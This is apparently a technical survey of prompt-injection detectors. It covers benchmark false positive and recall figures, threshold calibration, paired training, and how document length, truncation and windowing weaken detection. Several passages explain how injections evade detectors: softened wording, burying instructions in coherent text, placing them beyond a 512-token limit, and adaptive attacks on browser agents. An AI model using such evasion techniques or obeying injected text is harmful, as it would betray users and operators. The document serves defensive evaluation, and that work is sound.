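With its threshold raised until it flagged only 1% of clean outputs, PIGuard caught 2.1% of the injections in AgentDojo. At the same false positive rate, it caught 95.1% of those in BIPIA, an older benchmark of emails, tables and code, but its training data had included more than 1,100 inputs from BIPIA. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model caught 69.4% in AgentDojo and 10.4% in BIPIA. Recall on one benchmark did not reliably predict recall on another, but false positive rates were more consistent. Most detectors that flagged many clean outputs in AgentDojo also did so in a second agent benchmark. An operator can measure the false positive rate without any attacks by running the detector on the application's own clean data.

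The threshold has to come from that data as well. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of clean short prompts and then applied it to clean emails and tables. Protect AI's detector flagged 40% of them and the larger Prompt Guard 2 flagged 14.5%. On NotInject the rates were 46% and 19%. Prompt Guard 2 did much worse here than in Liu's test because its threshold, set on the short prompts, was 0.004 instead of 0.5, and many clean documents scored above 0.004.

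### BrowseSafe++: the same page with and without the injection

The largest test on web pages is *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026), which uses 38,675 pairs of pages that differ only in whether the injection is present. In 32,187 pairs the injection comes from a live website, and the other pairs come from an earlier benchmark, BrowseSafe.

The researchers, several of them at the AI search company Perplexity, started with about 1.15 million pages that a deployed browser agent had read over a year. The agent's classifier had flagged about 603,000 of these, and the others matched simple text patterns. After removing duplicates, the team had three language models classify each page twice and kept the 5.3% that were classified as attacks at least four times out of six. Attacks are so rare in a working product that, even if the classifier had flagged every page that was kept,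 at most about 11% of its flags would have been right by this standard.

Claude Haiku 4.5 then rewrote the text around each injection to protect privacy, but left the injection itself unchanged. Chen and colleagues produced every page as HTML, as Markdown (plain text with light formatting), as an accessibility tree (the outline that browsers make for screen readers) and as a screenshot. They used 29,500 pairs for training and 9,175 for testing.

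Sixteen general or specialised models served as judges. Their prompt told them to prefer "safe" unless malicious intent was clear. Chen and colleagues also trained BrowseSafe-Guard, whose text version is a detector with 0.8 billion parameters. Each cell gives the FPR, then the recall, which follows from the scores they report:

| Detector | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|
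| GPT-6 Astra | 14.3%, 97% | 15.1%, 97% | 13.8%, 96% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.0%, 98% | 21.2%, 97% | 19.1%, 97% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.0%, 80% | 3.8%, 77% | 4.8%, 77% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 1.4%, 98% | 7.4%, 94% | 5.8%, 92% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, stricter threshold | 0.8%, 97% | 0.9%, 84% | 1.2%, 83% |

GPT-6 Astra had the highest F1 score of any judge in every view, but it flagged about one clean page in seven. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged far fewer clean pages but missed at least a fifth of the injections. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to answer for 25% to 30% of pages. Its false positive rate was 7% to 9% on the pages it answered, or 20% to 24% if the application treats refusals as flags. Most of the judges return only yes or no, so an operator has no threshold to raise. BrowseSafe-Guard returns a score and costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the frontier models.

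Based on its best result, on HTML with the stricter threshold, BrowseSafe-Guard would correctly flag 97 documents in the million-document example and raise about 8,300 false alarms, so roughly one flag in 86 would be right. The clean pages in this test may be harder than average to classify, though, because they are copies of pages that had already been flagged or matched a pattern.

### Why Chen and colleagues trained on pairs

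Web pages are full of legitimate instructions, such as button labels and help text. A detector also learns any other differences between its two training sets. If most of the injected pages were forum threads and most of the clean ones were news articles, it could score well by recognising forums.

With *x̃* as the injected page, *x* as its clean copy and *f* as the detector's raw score, the training minimises

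loss = ½ × [ log(1 + exp(−*f*(*x̃*))) + log(1 + exp(*f*(*x*))) ] + λ × log(1 + exp(*m* − *f*(*x̃*) + *f*(*x*)))

The part in square brackets is ordinary cross-entropy, which pushes the injected page's score up and the clean page's score down. The last part compares the two pages and is large unless the injected page outscores its clean copy by comfortably more than *m*. For the text detector, *m* is 0.5 and λ, the weight of the comparison, is 0.75. Suppose the injected page's raw score is 2 and the clean page's is 1.5. The detector would flag both pages at a threshold of zero, and the loss is 0.91 + 0.52 = 1.43. If the clean page's score falls to −2, the loss drops to 0.13 + 0.02 = 0.15.

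Recognising forums no longer helps, because every forum thread occurs once with an injection and once without. A bonus for forums raises both scores equally, so it cancels out of the comparison. In the first part of the loss, it helps with one page and hurts with the other. The detector can lower the loss only by responding to something that differs within the pair.

Besides differing in meaning, the injection was the one passage Claude left alone while rewriting nearly all the longer passages around it, so the detector could in principle learn to spot it that way. The test pages came from the same process, so the test wouldn't reveal this. PIGuard's collapse outside BIPIA is a reason to test the detector on pages that nobody has rewritten. The benchmark also leans towards blunt attacks, with 96% of its injections labelled explicit. It could include an injection from a live site only if the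 agent's classifier or one of the text patterns had flagged the page.

### Page views and page length

BrowseSafe-Guard did best on HTML by a wide margin, possibly because HTML shows how a page hides a passage, for example in a comment or an invisible element, while in Markdown the same passage can look like ordinary text. The judges showed no such pattern, and GPT-6 Astra's rates were nearly the same in all three views. From screenshots alone, a second version of BrowseSafe-Guard caught about 93% of the injections at an FPR of 6.1%, while the best prompted model flagged 28% of clean screenshots.

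Chen and colleagues don't break the results down by page length. BrowseSafe-Guard splits a page into overlapping windows of 512 tokens and uses the highest window score for the page, so a longer page has more chances to raise a false alarm. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) calculates that, for a different detector with a 1% FPR per window, a 2,000-word document cut into 402 windows would have a 98% chance of at least one false alarm if the windows were independent. BrowseSafe-Guard avoids such high rates on average by setting its threshold on whole pages, separately for each view, but the rate could still be high on the longest pages.

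### What the adaptive attacks measure

The paper's most alarming numbers measure how often agents obey injections, and most of them involve no detector. Chen and colleagues gave seven agents 1,024 tasks each and allowed an automated attacker up to 64 attempts per task. The first attempt used the original injection, and later attempts used versions revised in response to what the agent did. The original injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4.0% of the tasks. After revision, the attack success rate was 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5, and 79% to 95% against the other five. These rates don't measure how often GPT-5.5 or any other model would miss an injection when used as a judge, because a model can follow an injection that it is able to detect. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an original injection, the same model had flagged that page when asked to classify it.

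Only one experiment put BrowseSafe-Guard in front of an agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The detector blocked 94.5% of the pages with original injections. Against the adaptive attacker, it lowered the attack success rate after 64 attempts from 93.6% to 84.2%, and nearly all the successful attacks were on pages it had let through. It flagged 6.9% of the clean pages, and when there was no attack, the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 97.9% to 91.2%.

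## Why mildly worded injections score as safe

Most of the injections in BrowseSafe++ are blunt, but an instruction can redirect a model without any harmful or commanding words. An assistant that switches to French because a stranger's email asked it to has been redirected. Detectors often score such instructions near zero, as they do clean text.

Whether a text is an injection depends partly on what the user asked for. Suppose a company's file of house rules says to answer in French. If a user tells an assistant to follow the file, that line is a legitimate instruction. If the user only wants an English summary of the file and gets a French one, the same line has worked as an injection. A detector that receives only the file computes the same score both times, so it misclassifies one of the two cases. Meta acknowledges this for the first Prompt Guard, noting that inputs can be "benign or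 malicious depending on their use within an application".

*AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives its detector the user's task as well as the suspect text. In its example of a legitimate instruction, a grammar tool tells a writing assistant to simplify complex sentences. The detector takes a model's attention weights between the tokens of the text and those of the task, and a small neural network uses them to classify the text as containing an instruction that conflicts with the task, one that fits it, or no instruction.

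On simulated tool results written by GPT-4o, AlignSentinel missed an average of 5% or less of the conflicting instructions. Prompt Guard 2 raised no false alarms on the same kind of text but missed 70% to 100% of the conflicting instructions, depending on the subject area. AlignSentinel did worse on part of a benchmark from other researchers, where it missed up to 16%. It also needs access to a model's attention weights, so most applications still rely on detectors that use only the text.

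### Fixed thresholds, new attacks

Biswas, whose fixed thresholds raised false alarms on clean emails and tables, also measured how many attacks three detectors missed. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of 399 clean short prompts and kept it the same for every kind of attack. The thresholds were 0.028 for version 2 of Protect AI's detector, 0.004 for the larger Prompt Guard 2 and 0.021 for the smaller one. Since 1% of 399 is about four prompts, a few unusual prompts could have shifted these thresholds considerably.

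The attacks included 263 direct injections, from the same collection as the clean prompts, and 396 jailbreaks. For indirect injection, Biswas added instructions from BIPIA to the ends of emails and tables. Of these, 60 contained scams or misinformation. The other 150 only changed how the model answers, for example by making it translate its answer, encode it or write in emoji. The table gives the share of attacks that each detector missed:

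| Detector | Direct injections | Jailbreaks | Scams and misinformation in documents | Behaviour changes in documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, version 2 | 55% | 14% | 65% | 69% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 53% | 1% | 22% | 69% |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | 84% | 8% | 90% | 97% |

All three detectors did well on jailbreaks, which resemble the attacks their developers trained them to catch. The results in the last column are worse than they look because the detectors also flagged clean documents. Protect AI's detector flagged 40% of the clean documents but only 31% of those with a behaviour-changing instruction, so a flag was weak evidence that a document was clean. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 flagged 2.7% of the clean documents and 3.3% of the injected ones. The AUCs for behaviour changes were 0.42 for Protect AI's detector, 0.63 for the larger Prompt Guard 2 and 0.59 for the smaller one.

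Some of these instructions may be too innocent to count as attacks, but it is hard to say which. Biswas dropped BIPIA's everyday tasks, such as recommending a book, because a detector is arguably right to score those low. Biswas also mentions translating a response as a harmless task, yet kept BIPIA's translation category, which both larger detectors missed more often than any other (90% and 83% of the time).

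Models still followed many of the instructions that detectors missed. Biswas asked two small open models, Qwen2.5 7B and 3B, to summarise the injected documents. The 7B model followed 41% of the injections and the 3B model followed 43%, and the injections that detectors missed succeeded about as often as the ones they caught. Protect AI's detector had missed 64% of the injections that succeeded on the 7B model and 68% of those that succeeded on the 3B. The larger Prompt Guard 2 had missed 60% and 53%, respectively. Neither model had any other defence, and a newer model might have ignored more of the instructions.

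This study has one author, 150 behaviour-changing attacks, and documents from a single benchmark. The two larger detectors' 69% miss rate has a 95% confidence interval of 62% to 77%. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) found a similar weakness using a larger collection that included BIPIA and other sources of indirect injection. There, Prompt Guard 2 caught 37% of the indirect injections and Protect AI's detector caught 8%.

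### How low the missed attacks score

Biswas also measured how safe each detector rated the attacks it missed. Severity is the average of 1 − *p* over the attacks a detector missed, where *p* is the detector's score for each attack. For example, three missed attacks with scores of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.006 give a severity of 0.997. Severity was 0.99 or more for every detector and every type of attack with at least ten misses, while miss rates ranged from 1% to 97%.

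The low thresholds partly explain that result. A detector misses an attack only if *p* is below the threshold *t*, so severity always exceeds 1 − *t*. For the larger Prompt Guard 2, whose threshold was 0.004, severity had to exceed 0.996. Biswas acknowledges this floor and reports that the missed attacks had average scores of about 0.001 to 0.007, between a thirtieth and half of the detector's threshold.

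*From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It used a threshold of 0.5, so severity could have been as low as 0.5. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model missed 39,119 attacks and gave them an average score of 0.011, for a severity of 0.989. Most of these attacks came from BIPIA, apparently including the everyday tasks that Biswas left out, so some of the low scores may have been reasonable.

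The usual check on a detector's scores is calibration. A detector is well calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the texts it scores at 0.2 are attacks. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), one groups the texts into bins by score and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × | mean score in bin *b* − share of attacks in bin *b* |

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of texts in bin *b* and *N* is the total. Suppose a detector gives 10,000 clean texts and 10 attacks the same score of 0.001. The share of attacks is also about 0.001, so the ECE is practically zero, even though the detector can't distinguish the attacks from the clean texts. The error computed on the attacks alone is 0.999.

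On scams and misinformation, the larger Prompt Guard 2 had a low expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.062, but its error on the attacks alone was 0.907. Only 60 of the 838 texts were attacks, so a program that scored every text at zero would have had an ECE of 0.072.

High severity means that an operator can't use the score to pick out missed attacks for a second look, because they score like clean text. It doesn't prove that the scores are miscalibrated. In the invented example, only one in a thousand texts with a score of 0.001 is an attack, so the score is correct in that sense.

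### Harmful content or familiar wording

To find out why the detectors missed so many injections, Biswas compared harmful instructions with mild ones that only change the model's behaviour. Each detector scored both kinds alone and inside the same set of documents. The table shows the average scores:

| Detector | Mild, alone | Mild, in a document | Harmful, alone | Harmful, in a document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
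| Protect AI, version 2 | 0.523 | 0.070 | 0.226 | 0.086 |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0.056 | 0.012 |

A detector of indirect injections should score an instruction higher inside a document than on its own. The only score that rose went from 0.001 to 0.005.

Biswas concludes that the detectors respond to harmful content rather than to injected instructions. The results for the larger Prompt Guard 2 fit this conclusion, since it scored harmful instructions well above mild ones in both settings and caught most of the scams and misinformation. But Protect AI's detector gave mild instructions more than twice the score of harmful ones when the instructions stood alone, which the conclusion doesn't explain.

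Familiar attack wording may explain more than harm does. Prompt Guard 2 is meant to flag only explicit attempts to override earlier instructions and, according to *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, does so whether or not they are harmful. A mild request to translate an answer contains no such attempt, so the detector does what its model card describes when it passes one. (Meta also tells developers that Prompt Guard 2 detects injections, so the test was fair.)

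Another of Biswas's experiments supports this reading. Adding a commanding but harmless sentence addressed to the classifier cut the larger Prompt Guard 2's miss rate from 56% to 4% and that of Protect AI's detector from 68% to 19%. Biswas designed these follow-up experiments after seeing the main results and says others should repeat them on new detectors and data.

### When ordinary text hides the instruction

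Protect AI's detector could have dropped from 0.523 to 0.070 because the document around the instruction reads like ordinary text, or just because it makes the input longer. To separate these two causes, Biswas surrounded the same mild instructions with either a coherent document or neutral padding, in matching lengths of up to 600 characters.

The average score was 0.007 with 600 characters of coherent text and 0.600 with the same amount of padding. If length were the cause, both scores would have fallen. At this length, coherence, or something else that distinguishes a real document from padding, hid the instruction. Adding padding raised the score, however, so some of the gap comes from the padding. The larger Prompt Guard 2 gave scores close to zero with either kind of text, as it did for the instruction alone, so the experiment doesn't show whether context affects it.

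Fomin's results suggest why a coherent document might have this effect. Many collections used to train detectors are entirely clean or entirely malicious, so a detector can learn to recognise the source of a text instead of the attack. Chen and colleagues used paired pages to try to prevent this shortcut. Fomin trained classifiers on a language model's activations for texts from 18 collections. When the training data included other texts from the same collections as the test data, the AUC was 0.996. When Fomin left out each collection in turn and tested on it, the AUC fell to 0.912. For one collection of clean business emails, leaving it out of the training data raised the share wrongly flagged from about 1% to 17%.

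A detector that has learned to treat email-like text as safe might give an injection a lower score when it appears inside an email. However, Fomin's classifiers work differently from Protect AI's, and nobody has shown that this learned association is why the scores from Protect AI's detector fall.

The experiment can't show what happens in a document of thousands of words, because six hundred characters is roughly 100 English words. The injected documents in the main test were short too, with a median of 19 tokens and a maximum of 206, so all of them fitted within the detectors' 512-token limit, which a long report would exceed. Biswas also always put the injection at the end.

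### Softer wording can cost the attacker

Mild wording can help an injection get past a detector, but it may also make a model less likely to follow the injection. Biswas had a language model reword 91 injections to read like ordinary prose and, for each detector, kept the versions it scored lowest. The miss rate rose from 59% to 99% for the larger Prompt Guard 2 and from 65% to 87% for Protect AI's detector. But against Qwen2.5 3B, the original injections had succeeded 38% of the time, while the two reworded sets succeeded only 15% and 20% of the time.

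After rewording, 15% of injections both evaded Prompt Guard 2 and worked, and 16% did so against Protect AI's detector. Biswas considers these rates a lower bound because the rewording was a simple automated process. Rewording also reduced the effectiveness of some of the strongest injections by less. All 13 injections that asked for emoji worked in their original form. After rewording, nine evaded Protect AI's detector and still worked, and four did so against Prompt Guard 2.

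### The judge's threshold, and whether recalibration would help

Biswas also tried Qwen2.5 7B as a language-model judge. The score was the probability the model gave to "yes" when asked whether a text contained an injection, and Biswas set the threshold on the same clean prompts as before. On the behaviour-changing instructions, the judge had an AUC of 0.909, far above the classifiers' 0.42 to 0.63, so it usually scored injected documents higher than clean ones. It still missed 80.5% of these injections because their scores were below the threshold.

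For this reason, *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) treats ranking texts and deciding which to block as separate problems. One could reply to Biswas that the judge only needs a lower threshold, since it flagged just 0.1% of the clean documents and could flag more while staying within a 1% false positive rate.

Recalibration would probably help the judge, but Biswas doesn't report how much. The judge's AUC of 0.909 and its recall of 19.5% at a 0.1% FPR are compatible with recall anywhere from about 20% to 92% at a 1% FPR. Lan and colleagues give a reason not to assume the high end. Their judge, GPT-5.5, had a similar AUC of 0.897 on a different mixture of attacks but caught only 8.4% of them at a 1% FPR. Changing the judge's prompt can also change both error rates. Fomin tested a Llama judge with four prompts, and it detected between 11% and 93% of indirect injections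 depending on the prompt, but the FPR rose from 1.4% to 18.9%.

Resetting the three classifiers' thresholds on clean documents raised their miss rates. At the original thresholds, the two larger detectors had flagged far more than 1% of clean documents. After Biswas raised the thresholds to bring that rate down to 1%, Protect AI's detector missed 99% of the behaviour-changing instructions, the larger Prompt Guard 2 missed 96% and the smaller one missed all of them. The scores of clean and injected documents overlapped too much for any threshold to separate them.

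Another form of recalibration, temperature scaling, changes the scores themselves. It divides the raw score *z* by a constant *T* before converting it to a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*/*T*))

With *T* = 4, a raw score of −4 gives a probability of 0.27 instead of 0.02. This is still below 0.5, and the ranking of the texts doesn't change. When Lan and colleagues applied this method to the larger Prompt Guard 2, the average score of the missed attacks rose from 0.011 to 0.287, but the detector still missed the same 39,119 attacks.

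Choosing a threshold more carefully doesn't make it carry over to new data. *ConformalGuard* (2026) sets the threshold statistically from clean examples to limit false alarms on further texts from the same source. This kept the false positive rate below 1% on familiar data, but GPT-4o's recall fell from 88.7% to 56.4%. The limit isn't guaranteed to hold when the source changes, and false alarm rates can vary widely between sources. Liu reports that Protect AI's detector wrongly flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30% and 67% of the clean tool outputs in two agent benchmarks.

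Familiar data may also give little guidance on where to put the threshold. In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) evaluated their company's detector on five splits of the same data. The best threshold ranged from 0.20 to 0.65, while the F1 score stayed between 98.5% and 98.7%. In *PIDS-Bench*, the tuned threshold of one detector varied from 0.01 to 0.904 across five training runs. Presumably few texts in the tuning data scored between the extremes, so moving the threshold made little difference, but it could matter much more for new texts that do score in between.

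An operator could instead send texts with uncertain scores to a stronger checker. Biswas predicted that this would fail because the missed attacks don't get uncertain scores. Lan and colleagues tried it with GPT-5.5 as the checker, behind each Prompt Guard 2 model and a commercial decision model called Jev. To bring the overall miss rate down to 1%, they had to send more than 91% of all texts to the checker, and the combined system still flagged 41% to 46% of the clean ones. That 91% would differ in ordinary use, since 88% of the test texts were attacks. The false alarms also depended on the checker, which Lan and colleagues set to put avoiding misses far ahead of avoiding false alarms. But the larger Prompt Guard 2 model scored 93% of the attacks below 0.5, mostly near zero, so a rule that sends the most uncertain texts first would reach many of those attacks last.

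## What length does to a detector

The documents in Biswas's tests were short. A scientific paper can have more than 10,000 tokens, so a planted sentence of 20 tokens makes up about 0.2% of it. A detector can average over the whole paper, read only the beginning, or score the paper piece by piece. Each option has a drawback that follows from simple arithmetic. Length probably also changes how a model responds to an injection, but there are few measurements of this, and the explanations are mostly conjecture.

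### Averaging

Whole-text perplexity is computed from the average −log *p* over all tokens, so an odd passage affects it less as the surrounding text gets longer. Suppose ordinary tokens average 3.0, which gives a perplexity of about 20, and a 20-token optimised string averages 7.0.

| Total tokens | Average −log *p* with the string | Perplexity with the string | Perplexity of clean text |
|---|---|---|---|
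| 100 | 3.8 | 44.7 | 20.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.08 | 21.8 | 20.1 |
| 10,000 | 3.008 | 20.2 | 20.1 |

A filter could easily tell a perplexity of 45 from one of 20, but not 20.2 from 20.1. The string's 20 tokens have an average −log *p* of 7.0, compared with 3.0 for clean text, so they add 20 × (7.0 − 3.0) = 80 to the sum and raise the average over *n* tokens by 80/*n*. Random differences between clean texts also shrink with length, but more slowly. If tokens vary independently with a standard deviation of 3, their average has a standard deviation of 3/√*n*. In 100 tokens, the string raises the average by 0.8, against a standard deviation of 0.3. In 10,000 tokens, it raises the average by 0.008, against a standard deviation of 0.03. Real documents also differ in subject and style, which makes the string even harder to detect.

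Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, left whole-text perplexity out of their tests for this reason, calling it "practically meaningless" for long attacks. They used the windowed filter instead, which cut the average success rate of GCG's optimised strings to nearly zero across 59 small models. In the example above, a ten-token window inside the string has a perplexity of about 1,100 however long the document is.

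Embeddings can suffer from the same dilution. Some embedding models average the vectors of a text's tokens. Suppose that every ordinary token has the vector (1, 0), and that every token of an injection has the vector (0, 1), as does a stored attack. If 20 of *n* tokens belong to the injection, the cosine similarity between the whole text and the stored attack is

20 / √((*n* − 20)² + 20²)

This is 1 for the injection alone, 0.24 in a 100-token text and 0.002 in a 10,000-token document. Real token vectors depend on the neighbouring words, and some embedding models don't average, so the decline may be less steep. But a detector like Rebuff, which compares a text with stored attacks, may miss an injection if it embeds a long document as one vector. Classifiers trained on such vectors may miss it too, as may detectors that use the average number of characters per token. *Defusing Explosive Prompts*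 gives dilution as the reason its detector, DeFuse, scores windows of 15 words instead of whole documents.

### Truncation

Many detectors discard whatever exceeds their input limit, as Protect AI's sample code does. Liu ran all fifteen detectors as their model cards describe, which shows what an operator gets by following the documentation:

| Detectors | Input limit in tokens | What happens to longer text | Share of a 10,000-token document read |
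|---|---|---|---|
| Three Protect AI models, JasperLS, TestSavant, PIGuard, Prismor | 512 | Cut off | 5% |
| Qualifire Sentinel, Sentinel v2, Wolf Defender, Horizon-Labs | 2,048 | Cut off | 20% |
| Prompt Guard 1 and both Prompt Guard 2 models | 512 | Split into pieces | All |
| Sheltron | 1,024 | Split into overlapping pieces | All |

The Prompt Guard models cover a long document only if the application splits it. Language-model judges accept much longer inputs, but an operator may still shorten the input to save time. Liu gave two judges only the first 6,000 characters of each tool output.

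Suppose a detector catches 90% of the injections it reads, and each injection is placed at random in a 10,000-token paper. If the detector reads only the first 512 tokens, it catches less than 5% of them. An injected paper and its clean copy get the same score if they differ only after that point, so neither a better threshold nor better training can help. Truncation also keeps the false positive rate from rising with length, because the detector never reads most of the text that could set off a false alarm.

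Truncation may explain some of the results in *PISanitizer* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which tested Meta's Prompt Guard on six datasets from a benchmark whose inputs range from 4,000 to 20,000 tokens, with injections at random positions. Prompt Guard flagged no clean inputs but missed 84% to 99% of the injected ones on five of the datasets. Truncating inputs to 512 tokens would by itself make a detector miss about 87% to 97% of injections at those lengths. On the sixth dataset, which consists of news articles, Prompt Guard missed only 50%, which is harder to explain by truncation.

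*Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison, although it tested a general text encoder, not an injection detector. The 1,120 test documents were 1,000 or 1,800 tokens long, with the relevant evidence at one of seven positions. The encoder was 28% accurate when it read only the first 512 tokens, its limit. Scanning the whole document in overlapping windows and keeping the most confident answer raised accuracy to 40%, but took six calls for the shorter documents and eleven for the longer ones.

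### Many chances for a false alarm

Segmentation means cutting a long input into pieces, scoring each one, and flagging the whole input if any piece is flagged. It avoids truncation and limits dilution, but every piece is another chance for a false alarm.

Suppose that each of *k* clean pieces has a false positive rate *a* and that the pieces are independent. A piece passes with probability 1 − *a*, and all of them pass with probability (1 − *a*)ᵏ. The false positive rate for the document is therefore

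*A* = 1 − (1 − *a*)ᵏ

A 10,000-token document splits into 20 pieces of up to 512 tokens. If each piece has a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%, the document's FPR is 18%. A perplexity filter with ten-token windows splits the same document into 1,000 pieces, so even an FPR of 0.1% per window gives an FPR of 63% for the document.

To find the per-piece rate that an operator needs for a chosen *A*, one solves the formula for *a*:

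*a* = 1 − (1 − *A*)^(1/*k*)

For small rates, the FPR allowed per piece is close to *A*/*k*, where *A* is the document's FPR and *k* is the number of pieces. Keeping the document's FPR at 1% requires a per-piece FPR of about 0.05% with 20 pieces and 0.001% with 1,000. Such a strict threshold can greatly reduce recall. If the pieces of a long document resembled PromptShield's test texts, scanning 20 of them at a 1% FPR for the whole document would halve that detector's recall.

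A rate of 0.001% is also hard to verify. An operator would need about 300,000 independent clean pieces with no false alarms to be 95% confident that the detector's true rate was that low. Setting the threshold on whole clean documents is easier, because about 300 without a false alarm would support a 1% rate with the same confidence. Those documents need to be as long as the ones the application will receive.

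Segmentation can make a detector's false negative rate look better than it is. In the example with 20 pieces and a 1% false positive rate per piece, a detector that never recognises an injection will still flag about 18% of injected documents because of false alarms elsewhere. With 1,000 windows and a 0.1% rate per window, it will flag 63%. A low false negative rate on long documents therefore means little unless the false positive rate is reported with it.

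#### When pieces are not independent

Pieces of the same document usually resemble each other. If one page of a security manual sets off a false alarm, the next page may well do the same. Suppose a detector scans 1,000 clean documents with 20 pieces each and wrongly flags 200 of the 20,000 pieces, or 1%. The number of documents flagged depends on how the false alarms cluster:

- If every false alarm is in a different document, the detector flags 200 documents, or 20%.
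- If the pieces are independent, it flags about 182.
- If the false alarms come in groups of five, each group in its own document, it flags 40.
- If all 20 pieces of a document are flagged together, it flags 10, or 1%.

The document's FPR can be anywhere from *a* to *k* × *a*, capped at 100%. When pieces tend to set off false alarms together, the FPR is usually lower than the independence formula predicts.

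False flags clustered somewhat in Liu's clean AgentDojo tasks, where a single flag could block a task. The tasks averaged 3.5 tool outputs each. Using that average and each detector's flag rate per output, the independence formula predicts that version 2 of Protect AI's detector and PIGuard would each block about 71% of tasks, and the first Prompt Guard 74%. They actually blocked 69%, 60% and 54%, respectively. Part of the gap arises because the number of outputs varied between tasks, which also lowers the share blocked.

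*Defusing Explosive Prompts* tested the effect of length more directly. DeFuse detects instructions that lie dormant until a later event, and flags a document if any 15-word window scores above a threshold. A new window starts every five words. The test used 500 clean documents of each length, all cut from the same collection of emails, and kept the threshold at 0.5. The last column below applies the independence formula with a rate of 2% per window, which fits the results well:

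| Words | Windows per clean document | Clean documents flagged | Formula with *a* = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 6.4% | 4.0% |
| 100 | 18 | 30.6% | 30.5% |
| 250 | 48 | 58.4% | 62.1% |
| 500 | 98 | 85.6% | 86.2% |
| 1,000 | 198 | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| 2,000 | 398 | 100% | 99.97% |

The close fit is surprising because neighbouring windows share ten words and so can't be independent. The formula probably fits because false alarms come in small clusters whose number grows steadily with length. It then works with a lower rate than a single window's. The first row supports this, because if two windows together flag 6.4% of documents, at least one of them must flag 3.2% or more.

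A threshold that suits short documents can therefore fail badly on long ones. In another test, *Defusing Explosive Prompts* set DeFuse's threshold on Enron emails, and it flagged 5.8% of the clean messages, whose median length was 200 words. The same threshold flagged 83.9% of government reports, whose median length was 6,690 words. When the researchers cut all the texts to 100 words and set a new threshold on the shortened emails, DeFuse flagged only 5.5% of the reports, so the reports' subject matter wasn't the main problem.

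Raising the threshold for longer documents can help if injections still score above the highest-scoring clean window. On 2,000-word documents, DeFuse's AUC was 0.998, and a threshold that flagged none of the 500 clean documents caught 97% of the injected ones. But the test attacks came from the same generator as DeFuse's training data. The higher threshold would miss an injection that scores close to clean text.

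### Instructions cut in two and pieces without context

Cutting a document into pieces can also split the injection. If the pieces are *w* tokens long and don't overlap, an instruction of *L* tokens (*L* ≤ *w*) at a random position has a chance of (*L* − 1)/*w* of crossing a boundary. For a 60-token instruction, that is 12% with 512-token pieces and 59% with 100-token pieces. If the instruction is split, the detector has to recognise it from a fragment, such as a condition without the action that follows it.

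Overlapping pieces prevent this for short instructions. If a new piece starts every *s* tokens, at least one piece contains the whole instruction as long as

*L* ≤ *w* − *s* + 1

When 512-token pieces start every 256 tokens, at least one piece contains the whole of any instruction up to 257 tokens long. A 10,000-token document then needs 39 pieces instead of the 20 it would need without overlap, which requires more computation and creates more chances for a false alarm. Sheltron's 1,024-token pieces start every 768 tokens and also guarantee that any instruction of up to 257 tokens is complete in at least one piece.

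The windowed perplexity filter in Jain and colleagues provides some indirect evidence that boundaries matter. With ten-token windows, it missed 17% of the 20-token strings from their adaptive search, 32% of the ten-token strings and 27% of the five-token strings. A 20-token string always fills at least one ten-token window, whereas a ten-token string does so only if it starts exactly where a window starts. But string length also affects how well the search can lower perplexity, so boundaries may not be the cause. Half a sentence might also affect a semantic detector quite differently from half a string of gibberish.

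Even a complete instruction can lose the context that shows whether it is legitimate. If an article about prompt injection quotes an attack and the sentence introducing the quotation falls into the previous piece, the detector receives what looks like a real attack. A request to forward invoices to a certain address is normal in a company's accounting manual but suspicious in a product review, and a short piece may not show which document it came from. Sending the user's task along with every piece would help a judge or a detector like AlignSentinel, but not an encoder that reads only the text.

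Losing context can also help detection. Protect AI's detector gave a mild instruction a lower score when coherent text surrounded it, so the instruction might be easier to detect in a shorter piece. The best size depends on whether losing context helps or hurts more. In LongPIBench, smaller pieces generally reduced misses but caused more false alarms.

### More instructions and weaker signals

Long documents contain more legitimate instructions. If a manual has one every 500 tokens, a 10,000-token manual has about 20. Harmless instructions are a particular problem for known-answer detection, DataSentinel and PIShield, because they can trigger false alarms. They can also mislead a judge that looks for any instruction to the reader. Geng and colleagues found that DataSentinel flagged every clean input in all six of their long-document datasets. Legitimate instructions may be one reason, but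 DataSentinel's checker was also trained on much shorter texts, and length alone might make it fail to repeat the key.

Attention Tracker has a more specific problem, because every additional token takes some of the model's attention away from the user's instruction. Suppose an attention head gives each instruction token 30 times as much weight as each data token. A 20-token instruction then gets 600/(600 + 400), or 60%, of the attention when the data has 400 tokens. With 10,000 tokens of clean data, it gets 600/10,600, or about 6%. A threshold set on short texts would flag the long document even though nothing had distracted the model.

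A real attention head could compensate by concentrating more strongly on the instruction, so this calculation doesn't prove that the share falls. The results of Geng and colleagues are at least consistent with a fall, since Attention Tracker flagged every input in their six datasets, both clean and injected. Its recall of 100% therefore doesn't show that it can tell the two apart.

Adding clean text can also change a language model's verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested five language-model guardrails, which judge whether a conversation is safe. Adding a single harmless, irrelevant document sometimes flipped their verdicts. These guardrails look for harmful content, not injections, but a model that checks a whole report for injections also has to read harmless text alongside any injection.

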